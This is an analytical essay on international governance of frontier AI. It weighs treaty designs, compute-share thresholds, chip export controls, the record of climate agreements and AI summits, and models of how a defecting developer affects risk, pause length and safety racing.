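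Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty to which both the United States and China would be essential. It would require government safety institutes to test every model above a compute threshold during its development. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally apply to military models too. It sets no penalty for staying out, though Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising inducements to join. The treaty would miss its main purpose without the United States and China, but if both joined, a penalty for smaller states might be a detail to add later.

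The newest proposal came in July 2026 from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who called for an international forum led by the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which compares his plan with those of two rival executives, reports that the forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Critics of all three plans fear that such rules would protect the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to obtain a certificate.

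| Proposal | Who must join | What non-members lose |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | No named state, but large markets in practice | Trade in AI products with certified states |
| Belfield | The main chip-producing states | Large supplies of state-of-the-art AI chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | The United States and China | Nothing specified |
| Altman | The United States, as leader | Access to frontier models and markets |

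Open-weight models weaken Altman's leverage in particular. A government that lost access to American models could run the best Chinese open-weight model, which is only about three months behind. For many uses that is a small loss, at least while Chinese developers keep releasing their weights. Losing chips is more serious, because a state needs them to run an open-weight model at scale as well as to train its own. Belfield's penalty therefore seems the strongest of the four, but it is also the most likely to drive a large country to build its own chip supply.

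### When such a treaty should take effect

States that accept firm limits will want to know that their rivals are bound too. For this reason, the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol took effect only once they had been joined by states accounting for a set share of global emissions, in the case of Paris, or of consumption of the controlled substances, in the case of Montreal. Share of compute is the obvious measure for an AI treaty, but compute is so concentrated that the threshold would be hard to set.

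The 2025 shares were 75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 10 for everyone else, so the United States alone would determine whether a treaty met the Paris Agreement's 55 per cent condition. The treaty could therefore bind the United States while China stayed out.

A state with a share of s per cent can block the treaty when the threshold is above 100 − s. The United States can block at any threshold above 25 per cent, but China can block only above 85, because the United States and the remaining states together hold 85 per cent. If the drafters wanted both countries bound before the treaty took effect, they would have to set the threshold above 85 per cent, and a small revision to the data could change the result. The table repeats the calculation with the newer shares of 72, 10 and 18 per cent.

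| Threshold | Who can block, 2025 shares | Who can block, newer shares |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | The United States | The United States |
| 80% | The United States | The United States |
| 88% | The United States or China | The United States or the other states together |
| 95% | The United States, China or the other states together | The United States, China or the other states together |

At a threshold of 88 per cent, China has a veto under one estimate but not the other. The result also depends on the measure used. Chinese companies own only a little over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a rule based on ownership would give China a veto only if the threshold were above about 95 per cent. Its diplomats would presumably insist on counting compute by location, or on including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Every government would also gain a stake in how analysts count smuggled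 chips.

The Montreal Protocol avoided some of this by fixing 1986 as the base year. A fixed year would stop states from adding data centres to gain votes, but AI compute grows so fast that the shares could be badly out of date before the treaty took effect.

Naming the essential states, as the NPT did, is simpler. A treaty could require ratification by the United States and China, plus perhaps twenty others, including most of the main chip producers. But any named state could then keep it from taking effect indefinitely. The 1996 treaty to ban all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Naming only two states would be much safer. Giving China and the United States an explicit veto would also change little in practice, since neither would accept strict limits for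 long if the other refused.

### When input control serves rivalry

States that control chips could use that control to make a defector follow safety rules, but they can also use it to hold back a competitor. Supporters of a binding core have to explain how other states could tell which of the two was happening.

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, an accord on AI supply chains. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have the strongest hold on chip production, were not among them. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网,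 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times.

The declaration covers much more than chips. Its "sensitive technologies" include software, materials and know-how, and its "critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and communications. It provides for five working groups, on policies for innovation, AI in key industries, supply-chain cooperation, a supply-chain security centre, and technology security and resilience. None has testing dangerous models as its stated subject. The signatories also did not agree to a common list of controlled goods or to binding limits on exports to China.

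Its motive is fairly clear. The Japanese news agency Jiji Press reports in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) that the signatories had China in mind and worried that hostile actors could gain military and intelligence advantages. The State Department released the text on 15 November, the day BIS announced the rule on overseas data centres. The rule took effect four days later, when Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen.

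The Chinese foreign ministry replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that states should not form closed, exclusive circles around it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. China has an obvious interest in that description, but the declaration has no obvious safety purpose that would refute it.

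Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supplies needed for AI. It started with a handful of countries, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity at its June summit. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Critics call it non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, but Bean considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Its growth suggests that many governments will join an arrangement built around AI inputs if the terms are light enough.

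Countries may be less willing to cooperate if joining means choosing a side. In August, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reported that the State Department had prepared a letter telling the June signatories to decide between the American coalition and a Chinese one. Of the five countries that now need licences for advanced chips, only Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, at about the time Washington put it on the list. Brazil and Indonesia have many reasons to keep trading with both the United States and China. An agreement that needs their data centres and customer records can't treat them mainly as possible smugglers.

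Governments that join may face opposition at home. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, describes protests in the Philippines against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

Belfield answers the rivalry objection by arguing that export controls already exist and are likely to continue, so his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access if it accepted verified safeguards. The logic is sound, but the policy of November 2026 does not follow it. The rule on overseas data centres applies according to where a company has its headquarters, so it would cover a Chinese developer that passed every safety test and exempt an American developer that skipped them. The US government may grant licences, but the published terms do not make them conditional on safe conduct.

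A control meant for safety would apply the same test to American and Chinese developers and would end when a developer complied. China would probably still doubt the offer after years of controls that served to keep it behind, and it would keep building its own chip supply as insurance. The United States would have to sell advanced chips to Chinese firms that passed, which is what supporters of the current controls want to prevent.

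## Whether wide participation changes what the largest actors do

Supporters of universal pledges expect wide membership to lead the largest actors to pledge too, since a government may find it awkward to promise nothing when most others have made promises. Critics expect the largest actors to do what they would have done anyway. The Paris Agreement provides ten years of evidence, and the AI summits held since 2023 provide a little more.

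### The 2025 round of climate pledges

Governments owed new NDCs, with targets for 2035, by 10 February 2025. Only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline, according to the climate publication Carbon Brief. More than 170 had told the UN that they would file within the year (Climate Home News, *UN gives countries more time to submit “quality” climate plans for 2035*), and the deadline informally slipped to September. By the end of that month, 64 parties had filed, and they produced only about 30 per cent of global emissions (UNFCCC, *2025 NDC Synthesis Report*). By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had filed, according to a later draft of the UNFCCC text from that month's climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. That left 27 parties more than 21 months late.

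The delay weakened peer pressure on the major emitters, according to *NDCs*, a review of the round by the think tank E3G. The European Union repeatedly postponed its own pledge, which left it poorly placed to criticize others.

The members of the G20 group of large economies produce about three-quarters of global emissions. According to the World Resources Institute, twelve of them had filed new climate pledges by 9 November 2025, including China, the EU, Russia and the United States, but India had not.

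China promised an absolute cut in its emissions for the first time, to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. This is probably the best evidence that repeated rounds of pledges can move a large emitter, but many analysts expected China to beat the target with policies it already had. The EU promised a cut of 66 to 72 per cent from 1990 levels, which EUCLIME (2025), a project at the Warsaw School of Economics, links to the EU's existing goal of a 90 per cent cut by 2040. Joe Biden's government pledged a cut of 61 to 66 per cent from 2005 levels in December 2024, and Donald Trump gave notice of withdrawal about five weeks later.

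Many governments are not on course to keep their promises. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a Dutch government agency's summary of the UN Environment Programme's annual assessment, reports that in late 2025 the G20 members were collectively off track even for their 2030 targets. Countries that are on track have typically set targets much weaker than their current trends would deliver, according to Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who worked on the next year's assessment. Such pledges have no depth, so even a perfect record of compliance does not show whether membership changed a government's conduct.

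### Projected warming before and after Paris

Before the Paris Agreement, projections of warming by the end of the century ranged from 3.7 to 4.8°C, according to C2ES. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now projects 2.6°C if governments carry out their pledges in full and 2.8°C if they continue current policies, as reported in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

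This comparison makes the agreement look more effective than it was, because the older range came from scenarios that assumed governments would add no new climate policies. A fairer comparison uses one group's estimates of warming under the policies in force at the time. In 2015, Climate Action Tracker, which assesses governments' climate policies, put that warming at about 3.6°C. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts it at 2.7°C, a fall of 0.9°C.

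Almost all of that improvement had come by 2021, when the estimate was already down to 2.6°C. Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years, and its projection based on 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C through the latest round. This is a problem for defenders of a broad but shallow start, who expected each round to bring deeper commitments.

The pledges still fall far short of the goal. UNEP's executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), estimates that the new pledges would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. A 45 per cent cut would be needed to keep any overshoot of 1.5°C as small and brief as still possible. A separate UN analysis of 154 pledges found that they would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if countries also met targets that depend on conditions such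 as foreign aid (Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*). These cuts are smaller partly because the analysis measures from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025.

Emissions are still close to their record high. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced theirs by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Nearly all of these countries belonged to the agreement for most of that time. But their growth has slowed, from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

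### How much of the change the agreement caused

Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, gives UN cooperation most of the credit for lower projected warming. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026) writes that without it, the world would be heading for well over 4°C, but he does not estimate what governments would have done without the agreement. He also mentions facts that support a rival explanation, that governments would choose renewables without a treaty because they are cheaper. Renewables made up more than 85 per cent of the power capacity added worldwide last year, and over 90 per cent of new renewable projects produce electricity more cheaply than fossil-fuel alternatives.

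Solar panels had become much cheaper before 2015. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), the American energy scholar Gregory Nemet traces the price drop to American research, Japanese and German subsidies, and Chinese factories. On his account, a few large countries brought about most of the price drop, partly for industrial reasons, and the rest of the world could then buy the panels. That looks more like leadership by a few states than pressure from many.

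The Paris Agreement may still have helped by convincing investors that demand for clean energy would last. It is very hard to estimate how much, because nearly every country joined, leaving researchers no useful group of non-members for comparison. The Kyoto Protocol was easier to study because it set emissions limits for only some countries.

Researchers can more easily measure the effects of national laws. In *Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions* (2024), Stechemesser and colleagues examined 1,500 policies from 41 countries. They identified 63 cases of large cuts, most of which followed a combination of measures rather than a single one. Some governments may have adopted these measures to keep a pledge made under the Paris Agreement, but the study does not distinguish them from governments that would have acted anyway.

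UNEP also points to both causes, finding that solar and wind have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts and that climate policies have had real effects on emissions. The agreement probably deserves some credit for those policies, since it gave officials a schedule for producing targets and a reason to defend them in public. But the evidence falls well short of showing that the agreement caused the whole 0.9°C fall, let alone the larger one that Stiell describes.

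### The American withdrawal as a test

If governments stay in an agreement mainly because everyone else does, the exit of a very large member should weaken it. In February 2025 Climate Home News raised the possibility that other countries would follow the United States out, but none did. Countries submitted more than 150 of the 167 new pledges after the United States had given notice. In June 2026 China's environment minister said the process would not stop "or even slow down" because individual countries were absent (AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026)).

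Counting only exits understates the retreat from climate action, because governments can also weaken their policies without leaving. Climate Action Tracker names Canada and New Zealand, both still members, alongside the United States as countries that are rolling back climate action. The two were probably not copying Washington, since both governments had reasons at home. Canada's, for example, dropped a carbon charge on consumers that many voters disliked.

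The American exit has a small direct effect on projected temperatures. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C by 2100, and UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) gives about 0.1°C. The effect on the pledges is larger. Full implementation would have cut global emissions by 12 to 15 per cent by 2035 with the American pledge, but would cut them by 9 to 11 per cent without it, according to a summary of UNEP's figures by AEA, an energy association. The United States, with about 11 per cent of emissions, had therefore promised roughly a quarter of the total cut.

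Smaller states could not fill that gap. At the end of the November 2025 conference, over 122 countries had filed pledges, covering almost 80 per cent of global emissions, according to EUCLIME. By August 2026 the number had risen to 154, but their share had fallen to 71 per cent, mainly because the United States was no longer included.

All these estimates assume that the remaining members will keep their promises. They leave out slower effects, such as the loss of American money for poorer countries. Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that Washington has stopped that funding, cut its support for climate research and sent no delegation to the annual talks for two years in a row.

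The states that attended COP31 failed to agree on its main political text, the "Antalya pact". The EU, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft without clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance (Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026)). A small group had blocked the language on fossil fuels (European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026)). Chatterjee and Kung mostly blame the EU for threatening to walk out, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its flaws (*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026)).

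Whoever was at fault, the American absence did not make consensus easy. Around 80 countries made more progress outside the formal talks, where they did not need everyone's consent. They endorsed a goal of meeting 35 per cent of the world's final energy demand with electricity by 2035.

Wide membership made the agreement durable enough to survive the withdrawal of the United States, the second-largest emitter, and supporters can fairly count that as a success. But 194 members did not keep the United States in or persuade it to limit its emissions after it left.

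### The AI summits

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and each produced a declaration that any government could endorse without accepting a legal duty. The declarations are less demanding than the Paris Agreement, because no state has to write its own pledge or report on it.

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 focused most sharply on frontier models. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed it. It assigned developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for making their systems safe, including by testing them. It also encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

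Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went slightly further in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to work with developers on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The United States joined this statement, but China joined neither it nor a shorter declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU.

The February 2025 summit in Paris shifted the focus to inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its declaration, which noted the voluntary promises companies had made at earlier summits but placed no new demands on frontier developers. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, as Guiao discusses in *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?* British officials thought the text offered too little on practical governance and national security, while JD Vance, the American vice-president,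 used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. A stronger text might have persuaded the United Kingdom to sign, but it would have been unlikely to persuade the United States.

The United States returned for the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which asked nothing specific of frontier developers.

| Forum | States taking part | United States | China | What it asked of frontier developers |
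|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 and the EU | Signed | Signed | Testing and openness about dangerous capabilities, as encouragement |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Work with governments on risk thresholds |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed | Nothing new |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 86 | Signed | Signed | Nothing specific |
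| UN dialogue and scientific panel | All 193 UN members may take part | Opposed the panel's appointment | Supports both | Nothing |

Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories tripled while the demands on frontier developers weakened. Four declarations are too few to prove that wider participation caused this. Each host also chose its own theme, and the United States changed governments between the second and third summits. Still, the American record is consistent with a link between wider participation and weaker demands. The new administration refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi a year later, when the list of signatories was longer and the text still required nothing of American companies. Its signature is therefore poor evidence that the other 85 countries influenced the administration.

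The Bletchley summit coincided with one useful change. The British and American governments each announced a public institute to test advanced models. Both institutes still exist, though their governments have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The two governments had the money and technical staff to create them without any declaration, but the summit gave them an occasion to do so and may have made companies readier to cooperate. It's hard to find a comparable result from the larger gatherings in Paris and New Delhi.

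Supporters could reply that four summits in under three years are too few to judge the forums by, since the UN climate talks took more than twenty years to produce the Paris Agreement. That is a reasonable defence, but forums that need that long are unlikely to restrain frontier training soon.

### The UN dialogue and panel

The UN's forums are the most inclusive. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two without a vote: a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments, companies and other groups take part in the Dialogue, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. States make no pledges and face no review, so the Dialogue has less influence over its members than the Paris Agreement has over its own.

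The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report. The General Assembly told them to inform policy without prescribing it and to leave military uses aside. The nearest climate equivalent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports gave negotiators a shared account of the science. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission, but an AI panel has to ask the developer what an unreleased model can do, and the resolution does not entitle the panel to an answer.

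American opposition hardened after the resolution passed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted for them and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China voted in favour and has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

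The lopsided vote had no obvious effect on American policy. Later in the year the Trump administration did agree to talk about AI, but directly with China. The administration already distrusts global institutions, and a large majority may even confirm its fear that other countries want to restrain American companies.

### What remains inside when a large state stays out

A climate agreement keeps most of its value when one large emitter leaves. Countries other than the United States produce about 89 per cent of emissions. If they cut theirs by 10 per cent while American emissions stay level, the world total falls by 8.9 per cent. Their effort is only a little less useful than before, which is one reason for them to continue.

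An AI agreement would lose most of its effect without the United States. The other countries have only 25 to 28 per cent of the world's AI compute and none of the three developers with the strongest public models. The signatories of the Paris declaration on AI could have carried out all of it, and even added a strict limit on frontier training, without affecting most of the training that the limit was meant to restrict. The calm reaction to the American exit from the climate agreement is therefore weak evidence that an AI agreement would survive a similar loss.

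China's absence would matter more than its share of compute suggests. A pledge without China would still cover 85 to 90 per cent of compute, but it would leave out Moonshot AI, the developer of the best open-weight model.

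## Whether one defecting developer can undo the restraint of the rest

If Moonshot AI or any other developer carried on while its rivals held back, the damage it could do would depend on how the effects of each developer's actions combine. Emissions add up, so a climate agreement loses roughly the cuts that a defector fails to make. Some harms from AI also add up, but one careless developer could cause others alone.

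### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Barrett describes two alternatives to simply adding up countries' efforts in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort determines the result. The world can eradicate a disease only if every country eliminates it, since one remaining source can infect the rest again. Under the best-shot rule, the largest single effort determines the result. American researchers developed two polio vaccines for use at home, and the rest of the world then used them.

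Whether one defecting developer can undo the restraint of the rest depends on the risk. The harm from bad medical advice is roughly the sum of the harm each developer's chatbot causes, because each careful developer protects its own users whatever the others do. Help with biological weapons is closer to a weakest-link problem. If four developers block such requests and a fifth does not, an attacker will use the fifth, provided that its model is good enough. Safety research is closer to a best-shot problem, in which everyone can benefit from the most successful effort. If one developer found a reliable way to tell when a model is lying and published it, every other developer could use it, though a defector might choose not to.

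For AI, the weakest link is the least careful developer that has a dangerously capable model. A state with no such developer cannot be the weakest link, so its pledge not to train such a model adds no protection. AI differs in this way from disease eradication, a weakest-link problem that does call for universal membership. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) makes the related point that the need for broad cooperation must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and their governments.

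Economists usually expect people to cooperate better on weakest-link problems, since nobody can rely on others to make up for their own failure. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. As predicted, people left the work to others least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

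This probably does not apply to AI. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to eliminate it too, because it could then stop vaccinating. The last AI developer to hold out has the opposite incentive, because it would gain the lead by continuing. Barrett notes that eradication would become a prisoner's dilemma if a country had no reason to eliminate a disease even after all the others had. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Restraint on frontier AI could therefore be as fragile as disease eradication but lack the incentive that helped eradication succeed.

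### A defector's own accidents

Suppose that each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period if it works without restraint, and a 1 per cent chance if it holds back. Suppose also that the accidents are independent, so that a failure at one developer makes a failure at another no more likely. These numbers are invented, but they show how the risks combine. To find the chance of at least one catastrophe, we multiply the five chances of avoiding one and subtract the result from 1:

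- with no restraint, 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%
- with full restraint, 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%
- with one defector, 1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 13.5%

Full restraint lowers the risk by 36 percentage points, while restraint by four developers lowers it by 27, or about three-quarters as much.

| Developers that hold back | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 76% |
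| 3 | 21.4% | 54% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 34% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 16% |
| 0 | 41.0% | 0% |

Each further defector adds between six and nine percentage points to the total risk of an accident, so independent risks add up almost as emissions do. Even a developer that holds back alone lowers the total from 41 to 35 per cent.

But the defector may become more dangerous when the others hold back. Customers who dislike the new limits and researchers who want to work faster could move to it, as steel production moves to countries without a carbon price. If the defector's own risk rises to 30 per cent, the total is 33 per cent and the four restrained developers keep only about 23 per cent of the benefit. If its own risk rises above about 39 per cent, the world would be worse off than if nobody had held back. The defector's risk could instead fall, since a developer without close rivals has less reason to rush.

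The assumption of independence matters even more. Frontier developers use similar methods, so they may share weaknesses. Suppose instead that the 10 per cent is the chance that today's methods fail at the next level of capability, and that if they fail for one unrestrained developer, they fail for every unrestrained developer. The total risk is then 1 per cent if all five show restraint, and 10 per cent whether one defects or all five do. Once one has defected, restraint by the other four does not reduce the risk.

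The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls such intermediate cases "weaker link" problems and treats the weakest-link rule as the extreme case. There is some reason to think AI developers share a weakness. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making a model's goals match what its developers intend.

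If Pachocki is right, even careful developers may be unable to get their own risk down to 1 per cent. If each restrained developer's risk is 5 per cent and accidents are independent, the total risk is 23 per cent when all five hold back and 27 per cent when one defects. Restraint by the other four still achieves 78 per cent of the risk reduction from full restraint, but that reduction is only half as large as it would be at 1 per cent each.

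### How much time a pause buys

A defector can also reach capabilities that the others have agreed not to develop yet. Suppose that the leaders stop today, and that they would otherwise have needed m months to reach some dangerous capability. The defector needs L months to reach the point where they stopped. From there it moves r times more slowly than the leaders would have done, so the rest of the way takes it m × r months. The pause therefore delays the dangerous capability by

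L + m(r − 1)

months. With an L of 3, about the current lag of the best Chinese open-weight model, and an m of 12, the delay is 3 months if the defector keeps the leaders' pace. If it moves at half their pace, the delay is 15 months. The table gives the delay in months for an L of 3.

| Defector's pace | m = 6 | m = 12 | m = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leaders (r = 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-thirds of their pace (r = 1.5) | 6 | 9 | 15 |
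| Half their pace (r = 2) | 9 | 15 | 27 |

If the defector is already at the frontier and advances as fast as the pausing developers would have, the pause delays nothing. This would probably happen if only one of the three leading American developers paused, because the other two are so close to it.

The formula also helps show whose participation matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that adding China to an American pause would raise L from about 6 months to about 24. Adding a hundred states without frontier developers doesn't change L unless one of them would otherwise have hosted the defector or sold it chips.

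The value of a few months depends on what safety researchers can do with them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range that developers know how to control. Racing leaves researchers less time at each level of capability to extend that range, and it draws people and computing power away from safety research. A pause gives researchers some of that time back. But the defector becomes safer only if it uses what they find, so the paused developers would have good reason to publish their safety methods and even help the defector apply them.

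AI may make short delays more valuable. One commenter quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* used to think slowing down was pointless. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knew, and now thinks six extra months might be decisive. But the same agents speed up capabilities work, including the defector's.

### What distillation shows about a follower's pace

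Past lags are a poor guide to r, because the followers always had somebody ahead of them. A follower knows which goals are achievable, can read some of the leaders' research, and can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, they will probably slow down a good deal once they pass the point where the Americans stopped.

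In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Anthropic has called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI.

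Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

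If the American official is right, r could be well above 1, and a pause without China might gain a year or more. It might gain little more than the present lag if the people close to the Chinese developers are right. Neither account is strong evidence, because the official has a crackdown to justify and the Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

The more Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, the more an American pause would slow them down too. This weakens the argument that the United States can't pause because China would race ahead, which people who blame distillation for China's progress often make. Chinese developers could still use distillation to reach the leaders' current level, so the Americans would lose their lead, but they would gain more time before anyone went beyond that level.

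Developers that start by copying can learn to develop technology on their own. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had supplied. Soviet physicists then worked out a hydrogen bomb largely by themselves and tested a two-stage version in 1955, three years after the Americans did. In AI, a follower that reached the frontier could also hire researchers from the paused companies, or rent chips that those companies no longer needed for training.

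Limiting access to chips would probably slow a developer more reliably than banning distillation. A company can disguise the questions it sends to an American model by spreading them over many accounts, but it can't easily get around a shortage of chips. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to at least double if it loses access to overseas compute, which would mean an r of about 2 if each release brought as much progress as before.

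### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that defects can usually reverse course, by halting the training it resumed or switching off a dangerous model it sells access to. But it cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. Everyone with a copy would have to delete it, so withdrawing the model would be like eradicating a disease. People wanted to be rid of smallpox, but few would willingly delete a useful model that they can run for free.

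Suppose a developer breaks an agreement, trains a more capable model, and rejoins a month later. If it kept the weights on its own servers, attackers had a month to misuse the model and other developers had a month to distil it. If it published the weights, attackers keep the model for good. Every other developer can also start from the new model, so for many of them L falls almost to zero. In the five-developer example, each group that alters the model without precautions becomes another possible source of accidents, though groups with few chips would find it hard to train a successor.

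The harm a release does depends on how well the world has prepared for it. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months in cybersecurity, so companies have some time to find and fix software flaws using closed models before open-weight models catch up. A defector that released the weights of a frontier model would remove that time. Barrett expects that if governments can't rely on each other to prevent a bioterrorist attack, they will spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Open-weight models give governments the same reason to invest in faster software repairs and better detection of outbreaks.

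An agreement could require developers to test a model before they publish its weights, even if it left other decisions to them. American developers and officials worry that open-weight models put advanced capabilities beyond any single company's or government's control, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But few of them want to forbid publication altogether. Willison reports that Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, though it wants to stop industrial-scale distillation.

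### Pressure on the others to resume

The restrained developers may not keep their promises if one of them, or an outsider, goes ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can reduce everyone's precautions.

In the model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity, so if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

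The effect is easiest to see when all the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of success if it wins. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to it. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

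s ≤ Δ/e

With an e of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader sets its safety level at 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the second team closes the gap to 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The leader is as worried about disaster as before, but being as careful as before could now lose it the race. If e falls to 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.4 with the same lead of 0.2. A defector that catches up with a group of paused developers would put them under the same kind of pressure.

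More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 2. At that value, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Enmity (e) | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
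|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

However, extra teams can make the race slightly safer when capability matters greatly and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only teams with low capability take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be one of them. With an e of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

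The model's teams choose their safety levels without making promises or punishing broken ones, though both matter for an agreement. The teams also all believe that precautions prevent disasters, whereas a developer that thinks the dangers are a hoax would skip precautions even with a comfortable lead.

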